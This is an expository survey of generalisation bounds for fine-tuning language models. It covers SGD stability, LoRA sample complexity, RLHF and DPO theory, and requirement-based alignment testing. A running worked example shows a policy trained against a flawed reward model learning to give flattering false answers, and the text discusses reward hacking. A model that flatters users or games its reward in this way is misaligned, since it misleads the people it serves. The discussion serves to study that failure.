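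In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Ben Recht and Yoram Singer calculated such a limit for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example or a small batch at a time. Imagine two training runs that see the examples in the same order but differ in one example. Three conditions keep the resulting models close:

- The loss is convex and smooth, meaning that it has a single valley and its slope changes at a limited rate $\beta$.
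- Each step size $\alpha_t$ is at most $2/\beta$. Under these conditions, a step on a shared example cannot move the two models further apart.
- The gradient is never longer than $L$. A step on the differing example then separates the models by at most $2\alpha_tL$.

A distance between the models changes the loss by at most $L$ times that distance. Since each step uses one example, averaging over which example differs gives the version of the bound in Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*:

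$$\mathbb E[R-\hat R]\le\frac{2L^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t .$$

The limit depends on the number of steps, their size and the steepness of the loss, but not on the number of parameters. Because it grows with the number of steps, it gives a theoretical reason to stop training early. More data doesn't always lower the limit on the gap. If a developer doubles the dataset but keeps the same step size and number of passes, the sum doubles too, and the limit stays the same.

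The bound's numerical value can be useless even when all three conditions hold. For example, a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal features has a convex loss. If there are 4,096 features of typical size 1, the gradient of the usual logistic loss can have a length of 64, and the step size must stay below about 0.002. Three passes at a step size of 0.001 then give a bound of about 25 nats, while random guessing between two classes has a loss of only 0.69 nats.

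Fine-tuning the language model itself breaks the first condition, because the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. A step on a shared example can then multiply the distance between the two models by up to $1+\alpha\beta$. Even if $\alpha\beta$ is only 0.001, three passes over 10,000 examples could increase an early difference by a factor of $10^{13}$. The step sizes have to shrink quickly during training to limit this growth. Similar stability arguments exist for RLHF, with their own assumptions.

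### Computing stability instead of assuming it

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker replaced these conditions with a computation in October 2026. They follow the training run with a method called Abstract Gradient Training, which keeps an interval for every weight instead of a single value. At each step, the method computes the range of gradients that could occur if up to $k$ training examples had been different, and widens the intervals to match. The final intervals contain every model that training could have produced from any such dataset. A second calculation finds the range of losses these models could have on a given input, and the width of this range bounds how much changing the data could affect that loss.

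This only describes stability around the dataset that the developer happens to have, whereas the expected gap is an average over all datasets. To connect the two, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker borrow an idea from differential privacy, which limits how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. They multiply the stability value of each possible dataset by $e^{-k/\sqrt m}$, where $k$ is the number of examples in which it differs from the real dataset and $m$ is the total number of examples, and then take the largest result. With 10,000 examples, the stability value of a dataset that differs in 100 of them is reduced to 37% of its original size. Multiplying the largest result by about 3.9 gives a limit on the expected gap at 95% confidence. Unlike uniform stability, this limit depends on the actual data, so it can differ between true labels and random ones.

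The intervals are valid but can be much too wide. If a weight $w$ lies between $-1$ and 1, interval arithmetic puts $w-w$ between $-2$ and 2, although the difference is always 0. This excess width accumulates with every layer and every training step, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker found that the bounds became looser for deeper networks.

Their experiments cover a synthetic two-class dataset, MNIST and ImageNet images, and a set of Twitter messages labelled as hate speech or not. In the Twitter experiment, they trained a classification head on text representations from Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B or Llama-3.2-1B. The language models' weights did not change, so this is very different from fine-tuning a model to write better answers. Their reported bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other computable bounds with a valid proof. An approximate method they tested for comparison often gave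 a limit below the true gap.

A tighter bound can still be uninformative. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe their bounds as non-vacuous provided that the set of reachable weights is bounded. When the loss has no upper limit, any finite bound counts as non-vacuous in this sense, even if it allows a loss far worse than that of random guessing.

They also warn that a smaller bound may come from a more accurate interval calculation rather than from better generalisation. For example, their bounds tightened when they clipped gradients to a smaller maximum size. Clipping limits the influence of each example, which could reduce the true gap, but it also slows the growth of the intervals, and the bound alone does not show how much each effect contributed.

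### Two rates for LoRA

Xu and Raginsky's bound covers only an average over many runs, while a developer usually has one. Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, prove a bound for a single run in which one LoRA factor is random and frozen. It holds with high probability over both the data and the random factor. Leaving out a small term for the failure probability, the gap is at most

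$$4\min\left\{1,\;6\sqrt{\frac{q\,a}{m}}\right\}$$

for every possible adapter at once. Here $q$ is the number of trained values, which is proportional to the rank $r$, and $a$ depends on the network's depth and the logarithm of its weights' size. The proof covers the set of possible adapters with a fine grid and applies a more refined version of the union bound to the grid points. Their number grows exponentially with $q$, so its logarithm grows in proportion to $q$, and the gap is of the order of $\sqrt{r/m}$.

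If $a=1$, this limit drops below 100% only with more than 576 examples per trained value. The rank-8 factor in the earlier example has 32,768 trained values, so it would need almost 19 million examples. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives its maximum of 4.

Kratsios and colleagues add what they call a matching lower bound. In their example, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the right answer is always 0, and the adapter makes the network return its input unchanged. The population loss is 1/2, and the training loss is the share of ones in the training set. The gap is therefore the difference between that share and 1/2, which is typically about $1/(2\sqrt m)$ for $m$ training examples, or half a percentage point for 10,000. The theorem as printed guarantees only that the gap exceeds $1/m$.

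This lower bound matches the upper bound only in how it depends on the number of examples. It does not depend on the rank, so it doesn't show that a higher rank makes the gap larger, and it would be the same for a model fixed before any data were seen. The proof also appears to need a rank at least as large as the width of each layer, because otherwise the trained factor cannot fully cancel the frozen one, but the theorem assumes a smaller rank. The proof may be repairable, since almost any adapter whose loss varies between inputs would produce a gap of the same order.

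*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained adapter is on new data than the best adapter of its kind. For a $d\times d$ matrix, the rate is of the order of $rd/m$ up to a logarithm, without the square root. When $rd/m$ is well below 1, removing the square root makes the rate much smaller, for example 0.01 instead of 0.1.

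A simpler problem shows how both rates can be right. If we estimate the mean of a quantity with standard deviation 1 from 10,000 measurements, the estimate will be off by about 0.01. With squared error as the loss, this raises the expected loss on a new measurement by only about 0.0001, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. This increase is the excess risk, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. But the average loss on the 10,000 measurements differs from the population loss by about 0.014, and this gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. A small excess risk doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy, because nobody knows how good the best adapter is.

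The two papers also study different models. Kratsios and colleagues allow a network with many ordinary layers and any data distribution, but they freeze one factor in each layer. Arunan J trains both factors of a single matrix, followed by a fixed function, and assumes that training finds the adapter with the lowest training loss. The faster rate requires that the ideal update has a rank no higher than the adapter's, and that the expected loss rises quadratically around it. Without the quadratic rise, the theorem gives only $\sqrt{rd\ln m/m}$, which depends on rank and data in the same way as the bound of Kratsios and colleagues, up to a logarithm. Neither model is a transformer, the kind of network that language models use.

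The better rate does not make the bound numerically tighter. For $d=4{,}096$, $r=8$ and 10,000 examples, $rd/m$ is about 3.3. The theorem multiplies this by $2^{15}$ and a logarithm, so the bound is about a million with all the problem-dependent constants set to 1.

### What the lower bounds add

Arunan J's lower bound depends on the rank $r$. Its main version concerns a linear model with random inputs and noisy answers. The proof constructs a collection of low-rank updates whose number grows exponentially with $rd$. The updates are different enough that mistaking one for another substantially increases the risk, but so similar that $m$ noisy examples often cannot identify the right one. Any method a developer uses must therefore have an excess risk at least of the order of $rd/m$ for some update in the collection.

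Unlike an upper bound, a result of this kind supports the conclusion that no better proof or training method could improve the rate for every task in the collection. It does not show whether a particular fine-tuning task is that hard. If the base model already has most of the needed abilities, there may be far fewer useful updates than the collection allows for.

Even within its assumptions, the lower bound agrees with another theorem in the same paper only when the adapter's rank $r$ equals the rank $r^*$ of the ideal update. As stated, the lower bound grows with $r$ even if $r^*$ is smaller. But the other theorem describes a method whose excess risk is of the order of $r^*d/m$, however large $r$ is. This suggests that extra rank is harmful only if training minimises the training loss without any penalty that favours simpler updates.

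Arunan J tested this prediction by fine-tuning two small language models on 500 examples, at eight ranks from 1 to 128 and with seven random seeds. In all three combinations of model and task, the validation loss was lowest at rank 8 or 32 and higher at rank 128, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three. For RoBERTa-base on film-review sentiment, the loss rose from 0.271 at rank 32 to 0.642 at rank 128, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.8%.

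This pattern fits the theory, but every run used the same learning rate and scaling of $BA$. A larger rank then produces larger changes to the model at each step, so training at rank 128 may have become unstable. In that case the model would also do badly on its training examples, and the result would be weak evidence about generalisation. Validation loss alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

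## Bounds for learning from human preferences

In RLHF, the developer also fits the reward model to data, so a policy can score as well on new prompts as on its training prompts and still do something nobody wants. Bounds for RLHF have to track errors through both reward-model fitting and policy training, and most start from an exact formula for the optimal policy.

### The policy that training aims at

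For a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. If we solve it for $r$ and put the result back into the objective, the objective of any policy $\pi$ becomes

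$$\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so no other policy does better.

The exponential makes the optimum very sensitive to errors in the reward. Suppose the reference model gives a sound answer 99.9% of the time and a flattering but false one 0.1% of the time. On careful reflection, people would score these 0.5 and 0, but the reward model scores them 0.5 and 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy flatters in 12.9% of its answers. With $\beta=0.05$, it flatters in 95.7%, and its average learned reward is 0.98, compared with 0.50 for the reference model, while the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.02. Comparisons between random answers from the reference model would rarely reveal the problem, because only about one pair in 500 would contain the flattering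 answer.

This policy would fail even with unlimited training prompts. In practice, a developer has only finitely many prompts to train the policy and finitely many comparisons to fit the reward model. The comparisons may also misrepresent what people want, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct that.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual reward-modelling loss assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), earlier work obtained tight performance bounds only by assuming this model or by letting the learner observe rewards directly.

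Real preferences may not fit any reward function. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds of all raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, however many comparisons the developer collects.

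Comparisons can also leave the size of a reward difference undetermined. If raters always prefer one answer to another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, and the optimal policy depends exponentially on that gap. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, argue that the learned reward can therefore differ from the ideal one without limit, even when the loss is as low as possible. Some of these differences are harmless, because adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy.

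### Training on finitely many prompts

Earlier theory mostly bounded the error in the reward model and treated the policy as exactly optimal for it. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the true reward of every answer is known and study only the error from training on $m$ prompts, so human feedback plays no part in their theorems.

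Their model describes each prompt and answer by a fixed vector $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ features. The true reward is linear, $r=\theta^*\cdot\phi$, and the policy has the same form as $\pi^*$ but with its own parameters $\theta$. Dividing the reward by $\beta$ lets them set $\beta=1$. The gradient of the training objective is then

$$\nabla J_S(\theta)=V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features of the policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts $S$. If these answers vary in every direction of the feature space, the gradient is zero only at $\theta=\theta^*$.

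The first theorem assumes that, over all prompts, the average variance is at least $\sigma$ in every direction. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the only point with zero gradient in the region they consider is then the true $\theta^*$, provided that

$$m>\frac{128\,C^4}{\sigma^2}\left(\ln\frac1\rho+d\,\ln\frac{432\,R\,C^5}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$C$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, and $R$ is three times the greatest length of $\theta^*$. Suppose both lengths are at most 1 and there are 4,096 features. The total variance cannot exceed 1, so $\sigma$ is at most $1/4{,}096$, which it reaches only when the variance is spread evenly. Even then, the theorem requires about 200 trillion prompts.

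Most of this number comes from the proof. When the true rewards are known without noise, finding $\theta^*$ means solving linear equations, and 4,096 prompts are enough if each one adds a linearly independent equation.

Li and colleagues then replace the variance condition with a weaker one they call feature coverage. Every feature vector, including those of prompts not used in training, must lie in the directions that the training prompts covered, apart from a remainder of length at most $\epsilon_m$. This remainder must shrink at least as fast as $1/m$. Under this condition, the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order $m^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithms, and $d$ no longer appears in the rate.

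The bound does not depend on the dimension because the condition already contains most of the conclusion. Wherever the gradient is zero, $\theta^*-\theta$ is perpendicular to every covered direction, so any error in the learned policy's reward for an answer comes from the remainder. If $\theta^*$ has length at most 1, this error is at most $4\epsilon_m$. By the formula for the objective, the policy then falls short by at most $8\epsilon_m$, which is of order $1/m$ and so better than the theorem's rate. This argument requires the remainder to shrink this fast for every possible prompt, which nobody has shown for a language model.

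Without the coverage condition, a simple argument gives a weaker guarantee that again depends on the dimension $d$. Among $m+1$ independently drawn prompts, at most $d$ can contain a direction that the others together do not cover, so the chance that a new prompt does so is at most $d/(m+1)$. For 4,096 features, this bound falls to 1% at about 410,000 prompts. On average, the policy would then be optimal for at least 99% of new prompts, as long as the reward is linear and known.

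The hidden constant in the $m^{-1/2}$ rate is also a problem, because it grows at least as fast as one divided by the smallest positive variance in any covered direction. When $C=1$, a direction that appears in only one training prompt has an average variance of at most $1/m$, so the bound doesn't shrink as $m$ grows. The rate therefore holds only if each direction is either reasonably common or almost absent, but dangerous requests may be rare and unlike the rest.

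Training rarely reaches a point where the gradient is exactly zero. For gradient ascent, which uses all the prompts at every step, the theorem adds a term of order $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps. For stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step, the term is of order $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps. To match the $m^{-1/2}$ term, gradient ascent needs about $m^2$ steps and stochastic gradient ascent needs about $m^4$, which is $10^{16}$ steps for 10,000 prompts.

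These limits fall with longer training, while the stability bound for supervised training grows with the number of steps. They differ because the rewards here contain no noise to overfit, and runs on slightly different prompts approach policies that behave almost identically. The result is therefore a poor argument for training longer against a learned reward. Li and colleagues checked their rates only in simulations, and their tests of the coverage condition used 24 and 32 features.

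### When the policy leaves the reward model's data

A reward model is trained on answers generated by earlier policies, but RLHF uses it to score the current policy's answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a bound that accounts for this shift and for clipping in the KL penalty. Developers estimate the penalty from the log ratio $\ell=\ln\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ of each sampled answer, and often clip this log ratio to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ because a few extreme values can destabilise training.

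Let $\hat J$ be the measured objective, with the learned reward and the clipped penalty, and let $J^*$ be the objective over all prompts with the target reward and the exact penalty. For a policy fixed in advance, $m$ prompts with $n$ answers each, and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound with probability at least $1-\delta$ is

$$|\hat J-J^*|\le(1+2\beta\tau)\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}+A\sqrt{L}+\beta\,\mathbb E\,|\ell-\ell_\tau| .$$

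Here $\ell_\tau$ is the clipped ratio, $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution, and $A$ measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution.

The first term accounts for sampling and has the same form as the bound for verifiable rewards. With 10,000 prompts, four answers each, $\beta=0.05$ and $\tau=10$, it is about 0.044 at 95% confidence. If the developer chose the policy using these prompts, the term also needs a PAC-Bayes penalty inside the square root. With an ordinary LoRA, this penalty makes the term as useless as before.

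The last term is the error from clipping. A developer can estimate it from the log ratios of sampled answers, but collecting more data does not reduce it. Raising the threshold reduces this error but increases the sampling term. For the numbers above, the sum is lowest when the threshold clips about 4% of the answers. Similar reasoning suggests sampling only one answer per prompt if every answer costs the same, since adding prompts reduces the limit faster than adding answers per prompt.

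The middle term is the reward-shift error. To derive it, Tang and colleagues rewrite the average reward error on the policy's answers as a weighted average over the reward model's training distribution. The weight $w$ is how many times more likely an answer is under the policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r-r^*]|=|\mathbb E_{\mathrm{train}}[w\,(\hat r-r^*)]|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{train}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mathrm{train}}[(\hat r-r^*)^2]}=A\sqrt L .$$

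The bound is exact in the flattery example. The reward model is wrong by 1 on 0.1% of the reference answers, so $\sqrt L$ is about 0.032. With $\beta=0.05$, $A$ is about 30, and the bound $A\sqrt L$ is 0.957, which equals the actual average error on the policy's answers.

In general, $A$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of the policy's distribution from the reward model's training distribution. At 10 nats, $A$ is at least 148, and the bound is uninformative even if the reward model's typical error is 0.01. To keep $A$ below 2, the divergence over a whole answer must be below 1.4 nats. Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers reduces $A$, which is a theoretical reason for the repeated rounds of labelling that developers already use.

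The developer cannot easily measure this term. If the prompts come from the same source in both stages, the log ratios give an estimate of $A$, though a few extreme answers may dominate it. $L$ is harder to estimate because it compares the learned reward with the target reward, which pairwise labels don't reveal. Even if a panel of perfect judges scored 1,000 reference answers, there would be a 37% chance that they saw no flattering answer and so estimated the error as zero.

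### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so a bound can compare the trained policy directly with the preferences. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study DPO after a limited number of gradient steps. They track the reward margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. A positive margin means training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the dispreferred one's.

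Their main theorems cover a simplified model in which only the last layer changes and each answer is a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". Write $g(x)$ for the fixed features of a prompt, $\mathbf y$ for a vector that identifies a token, and $r_i$ for the margin of training example $i$. The margin $\tilde r$ of a new example with prompt $\tilde x$ then changes at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\,(\tilde{\mathbf y}_w-\tilde{\mathbf y}_l)\cdot(\mathbf y_{w,i}-\mathbf y_{l,i})\;g(\tilde x)\cdot g(x_i),$$

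where $N$ is the number of training examples. A training example with similar features and the same preferred token raises the new margin, and one with the opposite preference lowers it. The factor $\sigma(-r_i)$ gives more influence to examples that the model hasn't learned yet. If a prompt's features have little to do with those of the training set, this formula gives no reason to expect the right change.

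To turn this into a bound, Im and Li assume that the features form narrow Gaussian clusters, with two clusters for each concept. For the concept "risk-averse", one cluster contains statements that a cautious person would make and the other contains the opposite. The clusters share a common component but otherwise point in perpendicular directions. With $K$ concepts and $Q$ examples per cluster, and under further conditions on the clusters' width and overlap, training reaches positive margins on all its examples with high probability. The share of new examples with the wrong sign is then at most

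$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

This bound falls quickly for very large $Q$, but it starts from an enormous value. The experiments use a dataset from Anthropic with 500 statements on each side of a concept. For one concept and $Q=500$, the bound on the error rate is about 230,000. It drops below 1 only at around 5.6 billion examples per cluster. The theorem also requires at most $5Q$ features, which is 2,500 here, but Llama-2-7B, the model in the experiments, has 4,096.

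The qualitative predictions matched the experiments better. In Llama-2-7B, the representations of statements about different traits shared a large common component, and were nearly perpendicular once it was removed. When Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits, the margins grew more slowly when there were more traits, on both training and new statements. They have no comparable guarantee for answers longer than one token.

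A model can also have a positive margin on an example while rarely giving the preferred answer. If the reference model gives the preferred answer 1% of the time and training raises this to 2%, the example counts as correct, although the model still gives the other answer 98% of the time.

### Optimising an imperfect reward

The formula for the optimal policy also shows how much reward training can gain. Since $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\ln Z$, subtracting the average reward under the reference policy from the average under $\pi^*$ gives

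$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to estimate this gain before any training, by sampling answers from the reference model and weighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of $\beta$ need more. They compared the limit with actual methods on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score, came close to the limit at every divergence. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below it.

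These results measure how efficiently a method raises the learned reward. In the flattery example, the method that reaches the limit flatters most, so a less efficient optimiser could give better answers.

For an imperfect reward, the same paper bounds how much true reward the developer loses by optimising $\hat r$ instead of $r^*$. If both rewards are bounded, the loss is at most

$$c_\beta\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]} ,$$

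where the variance is also taken under the reference policy. A reward model that is accurate enough on reference answers therefore leads to a good policy. How accurate it must be depends on $c_\beta$, which can be very large when $\beta$ is small. In the flattery example with $\beta=0.05$, it has to be at least about 950.

This bound explains why averaging several reward models can help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that each reward model is drawn independently from some distribution, for example by training with different random seeds, and that the average over this distribution equals the true reward for every prompt and answer. The bound on the loss in true reward then shrinks in proportion to $k^{-1/2}$ for $k$ models, so averaging a hundred models reduces it to a tenth of its value for one model.

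The second assumption is harder to meet because models that learn from the same raters share the raters' mistakes. Averaging the scores of models trained with different random seeds can cancel out random training errors, but not these shared ones. If every model scores the flattering answer at 1, the average is also 1. The paper leaves such systematic bias to future work. It also cites a 2024 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, according to which ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking (raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure).

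### Systematic errors in the labels

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, asks whether more labels can overcome the limits of human judgement. The paper treats a rater as a communication channel. A label can carry at most $C$ nats of information about what the person wants, because people simplify what they judge and express it imperfectly. If the learner has to identify one of $M$ equally likely targets, an inequality due to Robert Fano gives

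$$\text{error rate}\ge1-\frac{C+\ln2}{\ln M}.$$

With 1,024 possible targets and 3 bits of information per label, the error rate is at least 60%. The formula does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower this limit.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each label concerns a freshly drawn target, which the learner must identify from that label alone. If a developer's aim stays the same, information about it can accumulate across labels, and four labels of 3 bits each could in principle identify one target among 1,024. The result therefore fits people whose wishes vary from case to case better than it fits a fixed policy, such as one on which requests to refuse.

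Cao also uses the capacity $C$ to limit the penalty in a PAC-Bayes upper bound. But the limit on the total information grows in proportion to the number of labels $m$, and the penalty divides that information by $2m$, so $m$ cancels. The limit on the penalty stays near $\sqrt{C/2}$, or 59 percentage points for one bit per label, however many labels there are. Cao doesn't measure the capacity of any real group of raters.

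Labels can also be systematically wrong. If raters consistently mistake flattery for quality, more comparisons make the reward model better at predicting their mistake, and more prompts make the policy's score under that model more reliable. A bound on the learned reward can then be tight and correct even though the policy misleads its users. To find the error, the developer needs judgements from a better source than the original labels, such as experts with more time who check the trained policy's own answers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead change the training target by replacing the single reward with many separate requirements.

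## The case for treating alignment as generalisation across requirements

A single loss can mislead even with unlimited data. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main example, a network learns to drive by predicting the path a human driver would take, given camera video and the car's motion. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the path the driver took. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, so a network that imitates them well will break the law in the same way.

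The average loss also barely reflects rare dangers. On a wide road, drivers keep a little to the left or right, and the network can lower its loss by matching that spread more exactly, although either position is fine. Suppose an obstacle appears in one example out of 100,000, and the network is equally likely to hit it or steer round it. The human driver steered round it, so the loss on that example is 0.69 nats, which adds about 0.000007 nats to the average. An improvement of 0.001 nats on ordinary roads is more than 100 times larger. A network that made this improvement but hit half of all obstacles would therefore have a lower average loss than one that avoided every obstacle without making the improvement.

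A PAC guarantee for the imitation loss would solve neither problem. Such problems can disappear in mathematics, where a sound proof checker tests exactly what the developer wants, but few other tasks have such a test.

Six years earlier, in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argued that a useful theory must distinguish "strategic" from "agnostic" misalignment, and claimed to prove that most algorithms then in use were free of the strategic kind. The newer framework does not rely on this distinction, because optimising an incomplete criterion can cause harm without deliberate deception.

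### A loss, a distribution and a threshold

Engineers who build driving systems already design separate criteria for stop signs, wide roads and hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua turn this practice into a definition. A requirement, which they call a "proxy", consists of a loss $\ell$, a distribution of examples $\mathcal D$ and a threshold $\tau$ for the acceptable expected loss. For example, one requirement could limit the imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another could limit the collision rate on a distribution made up entirely of hazards. The requirements themselves come from a distribution $\mathcal T$. "Aligned-PAC learning" looks for a model $h$ that minimises

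$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big],$$

the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement.

Once a model meets a threshold, lowering that loss further has no benefit, so smoother driving on wide roads cannot make up for collisions. The hazard requirement can also have a large weight under $\mathcal T$, even if hazards are rare on real roads. If $\mathcal T$ contains only one requirement and the objective is its expected loss, the definition reduces to ordinary PAC learning.

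### Measuring the mis-alignment gap

A developer who has trained a model on some requirements wants to know how it does on others. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which the model exceeds each threshold. Let $r_t(h)$ be the expected loss on requirement $t$, with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. For a distribution $\mathcal Q$ over requirements, define

$$R(h;\mathcal Q)=\mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal Q}\big[\max(0,\;r_t(h)-\tau_t)^2\big],\qquad G(h)=R(h;\mathcal T)-R(h;\mathcal T_{\mathrm{tr}}),$$

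where $\mathcal T_{\mathrm{tr}}$ gives equal weight to each training requirement. $G$ is the "mis-alignment gap". It corresponds to the generalisation gap, with requirements in place of examples. A small gap is not enough by itself, because a model that violates old and new requirements equally badly has a gap of zero.

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw $N$ fresh requirements from $\mathcal T$, test the model on $k$ examples of each and average the squared violations. The developer then does the same with $N$ random picks from the training requirements, again using fresh examples, and subtracts. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

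$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil,\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac1\varepsilon\right\rceil .$$

An error of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each, or 35,060 examples. The training requirements need another 35,060, for a total of 70,120.

Part of the permitted error comes from sampling requirements. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error to 0.025 for an average over 3,506 requirements. The rest comes from testing each requirement on only $k = 10$ examples. Suppose a model's true error rate is 50% and the threshold is also 50%, so there is no violation. The model will sometimes make six or seven errors, which counts as a violation, and the times it makes only three or four don't offset this. The average apparent violation is $1/(8k)$, or 0.0125. In general, this bias is at most $1/(4k)$, or 0.025, and drawing more requirements does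 not reduce it. Each of the two averages is therefore off by at most 0.05, and their difference by at most 0.1.

These formulas don't include the number of parameters or the length of the update. The model is finished before anyone draws the fresh requirements, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as a single fixed hypothesis, as in any held-out test. Comparing 1,000 finished models on the same sample would raise the number of requirements needed to 9,032. If the developer retrains the model in response to the results, the new model needs a new sample.

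An error of 0.1 permits large violations because the violations are squared. If a model meets all its training requirements and its estimated gap is zero, its true average squared violation on new requirements could still be 0.1. This would happen if the model exceeded every threshold by 0.316, or if it failed completely on a tenth of the requirements and met the rest. In the first case, a model with a limit of 5% on harmful answers would give them almost 37% of the time. An error of 0.01 would still allow complete failure on one requirement in a hundred, and reaching it would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

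### Cheaper estimates

The number of examples grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, because a smaller error needs both more requirements and more examples of each. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reduce this to $1/\varepsilon^2$ with a "multilevel" estimator. It tests most requirements on a single example, which uses few examples but gives a biased score. It then estimates how much the average score would change with two examples instead of one, four instead of two, and so on. For each correction, it draws a requirement and $2^j$ examples, computes the score from all of them and subtracts the average of the two halves' scores. Adding the expected corrections to the expected single-example score gives the expected score for the largest sample size.

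The two halves average to the whole, so most of the noise cancels. The variance of a correction falls at least as fast as $2^{-2j}$, while the number of examples it uses grows only as $2^j$, so a few corrections with large samples are enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove that, in the worst case, any estimator needs at least a constant multiple of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples and of $1/\varepsilon^2$ fresh requirements.

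However, the multilevel estimator has a large constant factor. With the sample sizes in the proof, an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 4.05 million examples and more than a million fresh requirements, while the simple method takes 70,120 examples and 3,506 requirements. The multilevel estimator needs fewer examples only when the permitted error is below about 0.0015, where either method needs around 20 billion. A sharper analysis could reduce these numbers, but for now the improvement is of theoretical interest.

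A developer who only wants to rule out frequent serious violations can use a much smaller test, with 60 randomly drawn requirements and 35 examples of each, or 2,100 examples in total. The test accepts the model only if its measured loss is within the threshold on every sampled requirement. Suppose the model's true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over a tenth of all requirements. The test detects each such violation it samples at least half of the time, so each draw has at least a 5% chance of exposing one. The chance that all 60 draws expose none is below 5%.

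This test protects against accepting a bad model, but it also rejects many good ones. If every requirement allows an error rate of 10%, a model with a true error rate of 1% on each would pass about 98% of the time, but a model with a true error rate of 5% on each would pass only about one time in 400.

### Training to meet every requirement at once

Minimising the average loss over all requirements would let gains on one offset violations of another, and a pass/fail score provides no useful gradient for training. "Alignment via Generalization" therefore uses boosting, an older technique that trains a series of models, each with more weight on what the earlier ones got wrong.

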